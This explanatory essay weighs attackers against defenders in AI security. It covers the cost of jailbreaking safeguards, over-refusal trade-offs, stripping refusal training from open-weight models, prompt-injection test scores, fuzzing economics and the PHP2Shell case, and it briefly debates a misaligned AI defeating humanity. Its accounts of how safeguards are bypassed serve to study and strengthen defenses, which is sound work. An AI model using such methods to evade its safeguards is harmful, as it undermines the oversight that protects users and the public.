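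More protection also hinders honest users. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, and the company acknowledges that they interfere with legitimate work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it could catch. A developer can make almost any filter look stronger by accepting more of these mistakes, so a filter that takes longer to break shows real progress only if wrongful refusals haven't risen too far.

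Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which makes it harder to get a good score by refusing everything. The index also tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks, though these are a much weaker test than an expert who adapts.

An attacker can also switch to another company's model. If one model costs more than $14,000 to break and another costs $58, the first company's safeguards may do little to stop someone who would be satisfied with either. Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards cost only $24 to break. For harm that any leading model could assist, an attacker only has to pay to break the cheapest model within reach, and that cost can stay low while the average rises.

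Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, make this problem worse. A user can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse requests and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Davies's team has seen much less progress with these models.

If only the most capable model can help with a certain attack, strong safeguards on that model can still delay misuse until a poorly guarded model catches up. AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer because people can use it to prepare. In a report covering models up to October 2025, AISI estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. That is time to fix some software or stock some medicines, but it doesn't give defenders a lasting advantage.

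### Public contests and continual testing

Contests put defenses under pressure that is hard for a small team to match, because hundreds of people bring different ideas. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their contestants collectively succeeded every time. This compares unequal efforts, more than 500 people against one program, but it shows that a defense can survive a good automated search and still have holes that people can find.

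Contests also supply attacks for later tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 public contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, and the company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026 it reported that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 6.2% of the time.

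If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards and about 12 for Neon's. Real attempts vary in difficulty, so these numbers are only illustrative. They also don't measure how the two models would fare if the contestants returned and designed new attacks for them. A private test prevents developers from memorizing the questions, but it doesn't let attackers respond to the developers' latest defenses.

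Developers increasingly run attacks continuously rather than only before a release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue after release. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, that much computing would cost about $1 million.

AISI's testers nonetheless found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, so this search was far from covering every route. Those hours of one team's work obviously cost far less than $1 million. But the developer's spending protects the model against everyone, and automated search may have removed thousands of easier jailbreaks that less skilled people could have used. A fair comparison would require knowing how long it takes to break the same model without that search, and nobody has published that figure.

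OpenAI's results for prompt injection improved more steadily. The table gives the models' scores on known attacks, where 1 is perfect. Connectors link a model to outside services such as email.

| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

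Scores on the connector test were almost at the maximum by GPT-5.4, so that test can no longer show whether newer models are better. OpenAI strengthened the attacks in the test that covers search and other tools, and scores there are still rising. Both tests use known attacks, so they can't measure how a model would do against an attacker who studies it. OpenAI later added tests with GPT-Red, an attacker it trained through self-play, which can look for weaknesses in the particular model it faces.

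### What a fix accomplishes

How much defenders gain from this testing depends on how many other attacks each fix blocks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Stanislav Fort, whose company works on AI security, told Fortune that patching what AISI had found would block only those specific attacks, not the whole category. AISI also expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks.

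FAR.AI's experience supports Fort's view, at least for some developers. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote a new version of each jailbreak using the same idea. Hundreds of combinations of these rewritten techniques worked against Grok and Gemini. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, patching one wording covers a tiny part of a route, and a defender who only patches wordings will never reach saturation.

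The results for Claude and GPT suggest that a defender can do better. Those models withstood the new versions too, although the techniques were the same. FAR.AI recommends several layers that don't depend on recognizing a wording, such as checking the model's answers, its reasoning and its internal activity. Its head, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against people who want to do as much harm as possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

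The best direct evidence would be how long a team takes to break the same system a second, third and fourth time, with a fix after each break. If every break takes about 6 hours, the fixes are barely reducing the supply of jailbreaks, but if the times rise from 6 hours to 12 and then 24, each round is making the next attack harder. AISI could have measured part of this with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after the first break. But a configuration problem in the version AISI received kept it from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

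### Designing a better test

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The tests in this section suggest several practices that would make the results more informative.

Testers should tailor their attacks to the defense they are testing. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defense and making it easy for outsiders to test. They also advise designers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, since designers often know its weaknesses best. An automated attack is a useful minimum test, but a developer who focuses on beating one particular attack may end up with a defense that stops only that attack. People should also check apparently successful attacks, because automated judges make mistakes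 that an automated search can exploit.

Red-team reports should give attack success at several levels of effort, including high ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a text-retrieval model with an adversarially trained version. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the search was small than when it could examine up to 16 times as many candidates, so much of the apparent protection came from stopping the search early.

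A single success rate can mislead in the same way when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot. For instance, extra safety training on a small Qwen3 model made an attacker that kept rewording its requests less successful, lowering its success rate by 23 percentage points. But Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute this attacker needed to succeed on half the requests rose by only 43%, and the compute needed by an attack that used ready-made templates rose by 16%.

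Testers can also estimate the effort needed for a chosen level of success without running the whole attack. Feng and colleagues turned their rule for repeated attempts around to give

attempts needed = n × (share resisting n attempts ÷ share still resisting at the target)^(1/α),

where a smaller α means that more of the requests are very hard. Suppose 40% of harmful requests still fail after 100 attempts each, and the tester wants to know how many attempts would leave only 10%. If α is 0.5, the answer is 1,600. If α is 0.2, it is about 102,000. Two models with the same score after 100 attempts can therefore differ 64-fold in how much effort a determined attacker would need. Such a forecast is only as good as the rule behind it, and it covers only the attack that the tester used.

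Developers should keep some attackers out of training and use them for testing. KataGo resisted the opponents it had trained with much better than it resisted new ones, and the same could be true of a language model. The held-out attackers should differ from those used in training in method as well as wording. If training used only automated attacks, for example, the test should include human attackers. Once a developer has trained on the results, the next test needs new attackers.

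After each fix, the same team should try again, free to change its approach, and the developer should publish how long the next break took. The developer should also rerun old attacks, in case the fix reopened a hole, and check whether harmless requests still get answers. This works only if developers hear about the breaks, since an unreported jailbreak stays open to anyone else who finds it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outside researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

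## Software security: finding flaws against fixing them

A jailbreak that testers report helps the defender only once the developer fixes it, and ordinary software has the same problem on a much larger scale. Attackers and defenders now search the same programs with the same kinds of AI tools. Both have to find a flaw. An attacker then has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, while defenders have to write a patch and install it on every machine that runs the software. Extra search speeds up some of these stages far more than others.

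### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

The returns to search are easiest to measure for fuzzing, which means testing programs with semi-random inputs. Google's fuzzers, running on more than 25,000 machines, had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects by 2020. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much adding machines would help. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs and simulated extra machines by counting, for example, six hours on one machine as one hour on six. This assumes the machines instantly share everything they learn, so the real returns would be lower.

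Using more machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same flaws, from nearly six hours with one machine to less than a minute with 512. But in a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the number of machines found only about the same number of additional new flaws. Continuing to add new flaws at that rate would therefore take 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times as many machines.

Flaws vary enormously in how often a random input triggers them. A fuzzer that tries a million inputs will almost certainly find a flaw that one input in 10,000 triggers and miss one that only one in a trillion triggers. Only flaws with odds near one in a million are in doubt. Doubling the number of inputs shifts that range to about one in two million, and the fuzzer finds the flaws in between. If there are about as many flaws between one in two million and one in four million, the next doubling finds about the same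 number again. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 flaws spread evenly over 32 doublings, or about 31 new flaws per doubling.

The pattern depends on some flaws being harder to trigger than others. If all flaws were equally hard to trigger, a fuzzer would find hardly any for a long time and then most of them at once. Some real programs did not follow the pattern. On three of six programs tested with the second fuzzer, the gain from each doubling shrank, and on the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than 8 did. On the library libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through. These six tests measured how much of each program the fuzzer explored, not how many flaws it found. The best count of flaws comes from only 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw.

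### What the same tool gives each side

Böhme and Falk's model also gives a way to compare two sides that use the same fuzzer. Suppose a defender tries D inputs and fixes every flaw they reveal, and an attacker separately tries A inputs. Let S(n) be the number of flaws that n inputs reveal on average. The attacker's zero-days are the flaws that the defender would have found by continuing for another A inputs, so

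expected zero-days = S(D + A) − S(D).

If every doubling reveals c more flaws, this becomes

expected zero-days = c × log₂(1 + A ÷ D).

The number of zero-days the attacker finds depends only on the ratio between the two sides' search budgets. If both double their search, the attacker should find as many as before. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number rises and then falls as both sides search more, because the defender can use up the supply of flaws. Here it stays constant because there is always another, rarer set of flaws to find.

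In an example from the paper, Google finds nothing new with 25,000 machines in a month, so it tries 2.5 million and finds five critical flaws. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so c is about 0.75. After Google fixes the five flaws, the formula gives the following results for an attacker who also searches for a month.

| Attacker's machines | Compared with the defender's | Expected zero-days |
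|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | One tenth | 0.1 |
| 2.5 million | Equal | 0.75 |
| 5 million | Twice | 1.2 |
| 25 million | 10 times | 2.6 |
| 250 million | 100 times | 5.0 |

Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice the machines has at most a 15% chance of finding a flaw. This looks like a mistake, because one doubling should reveal about 15% of the five flaws, or 0.75 of a flaw on average, which makes finding at least one more likely than not. But their law sets an upper limit, so the number could be lower where returns shrink faster.

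A defender as rich as Google can outspend most attackers and keep them near the top of the table. A small open-source project can't do this, and everyone who wants to break into its users' systems may be searching its code.

A better tool affects the balance between attackers and defenders much more than extra machines do. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose reactions the paper collects, pointed out that a smarter fuzzer can reduce the work needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. Suppose a new AI model makes each input as effective as a thousand, and the attacker and defender have equal machines. The attacker should find 7.5 zero-days instead of 0.75 if only the attacker has the model, and about 0.001 if only the defender has it. If both have it, the figure returns to 0.75. A few weeks of exclusive access to a new model could therefore be worth more than a large budget,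 which is a good argument for letting defenders use it first.

This assumes that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Someone else with the same tool can quickly find a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. If a new model lets each side find 100 flaws a month in a program and the maintainers can fix only 20, the other 80 stay open to attackers. More search by both sides then helps the attackers until the maintainers can write patches faster.

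### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The first could leave half-finished data behind if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, and PHP later treated that data as valid. The second could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request after an error.

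Most of the dates below come from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The date of the first recorded attack attempts comes from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer notices signs of the memory-limit flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit under an OpenAI program |
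| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw, and Calif shows that attackers could use it to run code |
| August 24 and September 18 | The security firm Wiz and then OpenAI report further ways to attack it |
| October 17 | First recorded attack attempts |
| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers leak online |
| October 21 | The patches come out, earlier than planned |

The search took 12 days. Writing and coordinating the patches took another 71, even though the developers had known about the underlying problem for two years.

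Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, an example of the rediscovery that Rescorla thought unlikely and Ozment thought common. But both teams were examining the same program at the same time because of an organized audit, so this one case doesn't show how often rediscovery happens in general.

A defender using one strong model can also miss things. The maintainers had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the PHP Foundation credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the memory-limit flaw was.

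Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates fit this claim, since the first recorded attempts to exploit the flaws came 67 days after the reports of August 11, but earlier attempts may have gone undetected. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, notes that Amazon also saw some exploitation before the public release, and suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

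### From a known flaw to a working attack

An exploit can also help defenders by making a fix more urgent. In 2024 PHP's security team had several possible fixes for the memory-limit problem. Each risked breaking older programs, creating new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus, had no proof that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and had more urgent problems, so work on the fix stalled and restarted for months. After Calif demonstrated the attack, fixing the flaw became the team's top priority.

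Attackers struggled to make an exploit work on many different servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26, five days after the patches came out, sensors run by a lab in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry had been spending its AI budgets on the flaws for about a week, and that there was still no reliable attack that worked everywhere.

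At least one group of defenders was apparently further along. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said it had an exploit that gave complete control of ordinary production servers, even under load and with standard protections on. The firm hadn't released it. If that is accurate, mass exploitation was possible, and the obstacle was skill or effort.

Successful attacks followed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on October 29 that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers linked to the US government. The attackers had adapted the PHP exploit to one company's firewall, with separate settings for different versions. The exploit let them run commands but didn't give them full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots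 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the exploit AI-assisted and reports that the attackers took over 25 servers.

AI may help attackers most in adapting a known exploit to a particular system. The target is fixed, the attacker can tell whether each attempt worked, and each additional configuration the exploit works on exposes more computers to attack. The attacker is also searching for something already known to exist. Böhme and Falk found that such searches speed up in proportion to the number of machines used, although they studied fuzzing rather than exploit writing.

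In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether "Black October" was a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question. Whittaker attributes this lack to the secrecy of the disclosure, which let the biggest web hosts prepare before the public release, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Some break-ins may have gone unreported, and at least one reported break-in may have had nothing to do with PHP. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

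### Writing the patch

More searching for flaws creates more work for maintainers, some of it wasted. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or couldn't be reproduced. AI tools help the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but The PHP Foundation says a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

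The main problem with the memory-limit flaw was choosing among several candidate fixes, because the team had to decide which programs it was willing to break. Writing code faster wouldn't have solved that. More computing can help test how many programs each fix would affect, but the choice would still be hard. The foundation has since hired more people to handle reports, and the team is changing its rules so that a majority can decide. In this case, those changes might have saved more time than a better search tool.

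The defense benefits from finding flaws only if someone also pays to fix them. Whittaker describes the foundation as badly underfunded and says bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. The companies that profit from PHP can supply almost unlimited searching for flaws, as OpenAI and others did in 2026, and still leave a handful of volunteers and employees to deal with the results.

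### Getting people to install it

A patch protects only the machines that have it. PHP is built into so many products, including firewalls, that some of the people responsible for patching it may not know they are running it. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixes for four branches of PHP but none for version 8.1 or older. Owners of servers running those older versions have to move to a newer one, which can break their websites, or find a fix elsewhere.

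Defenders can sometimes gain time by switching a system off. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. This is very effective but expensive, and no organization could do it every time an AI tool finds a serious flaw.

Suppose that after a flaw is announced, half of the remaining vulnerable servers install a patch each week. This rate is invented to show how much the attacker's speed matters. If attackers need four weeks to turn the announcement into a working exploit, only 6% of the servers are still vulnerable. If AI cuts the four weeks to one day, 91% are still vulnerable. To get back to 6%, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining servers every six hours. That would mean persuading thousands of organizations to restart their servers, whereas attackers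 can speed up by buying more computing power.

Automatic updates and preparing large hosts before an announcement could each close much of this gap. If one hosting company protects a million sites in an afternoon, the average rate at which individual owners install patches matters much less. Owners who never install patches are a separate problem. In October 2026 the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which agencies in several other countries also signed, listed eight flaws that the attackers had used, with identification numbers dating from 2014 to 2023. These flaws have been public for three to twelve years, so attackers need only a quick way to locate the machines that still have them, not a frontier model to find the flaws.

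Further search by defenders does nothing for those machines, and published fixes may even do harm, as Rescorla warned. As both sides search harder, well-run organizations could therefore get safer while neglected ones become more exposed. An average over the whole internet would not show this difference.

### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

The optimistic view is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so defenders who keep fixing them will eventually win. The PHP case offers some support, because the two flaws were more than a decade old. Removing them reduced the backlog of old flaws rather than just keeping pace with new ones. If AI tools can clear such a backlog within a few years, attackers will have to rely on flaws in newer code, which defenders can search before release.

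The security company AISLE agrees that the number of flaws is finite but thinks they are far from running out. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each more capable model uncovers some flaws that could not be found before and reveals another set behind them. Ten years of continuous automated testing still finds new flaws in the same programs. This fits the fuzzing results, in which each doubling kept finding more. AISLE has a commercial interest in a continuing supply of flaws, but one of its own examples suggests that some kinds are getting scarcer. A set of exploits that breaks into an iPhone can sell for $9 million, and prices have risen despite better tools. That is what one would expect if Apple's defenses were making such flaws harder to find, though demand may have grown as well.

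Both views could be right about different software. A phone maker controls the whole system, can pay for constant testing and can send patches directly to its users. The maintainers of a small library used in thousands of products have none of these advantages. Even a phone maker's software can become less secure if the company adds code faster than it cleans up old code. AI makes it easier to do both, and the result depends on how many flaws per line AI-written code contains and how many of them the developer catches before release. If AI triples the amount of new code and halves the number of flaws per line, there will still be 50% more new flaws than before.

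CSET's analysis of AI and cyber conflict also reaches a conditional answer. CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if the tools are reliable and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. PHP's maintainers only just kept up, even with a head start of more than two months. CSET expects AI to make digital systems larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, and to add components with their own weaknesses. Automation could also remove the manual controls that people fall back on during an attack. But AI could take over protective tasks that currently overwhelm defenders, and defenders have the advantage of being able to slow an intruder down, for example by requiring extra checks.

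### Has the balance ever shifted for long?

A more general argument for expecting stability comes from history. In the essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok responded to the fear that a misaligned AI could invent something that lets it defeat humanity. He pointed out that the share of people killed in wars shows no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. One possible reason is that rivals copy successful weapons, so whoever invents one soon has to defend against it.

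*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths are a poor measure of the balance. Wars may be more common when attack is easy, but they may last longer and kill more people when defense is easy, as in the First World War. Changes in territory may be a better measure, and they seem to have been much less stable than deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, while the four largest political groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%.

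The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later has trouble conquering anyone else. An AI might also use a weapon it doesn't have to defend against, such as one that makes the air unbreathable. The deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, which suggests that the worst outcomes can get worse even if typical outcomes show no trend. One commenter doubted this last point, because the deadliest recent wars involved more of the world at once and weren't necessarily more destructive for each country that fought.

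War deaths are weak evidence about software in either direction, but the argument about copying applies fairly well. Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI models within months of each other, and a security team can run an attacker's tools against its own systems before anyone else does, so neither side should hold a large lead in finding flaws for long. The reply's point about temporary advantages also applies, because attackers who steal a database or install a hidden way back into a network can keep benefiting after the owner patches the flaw that let them in.
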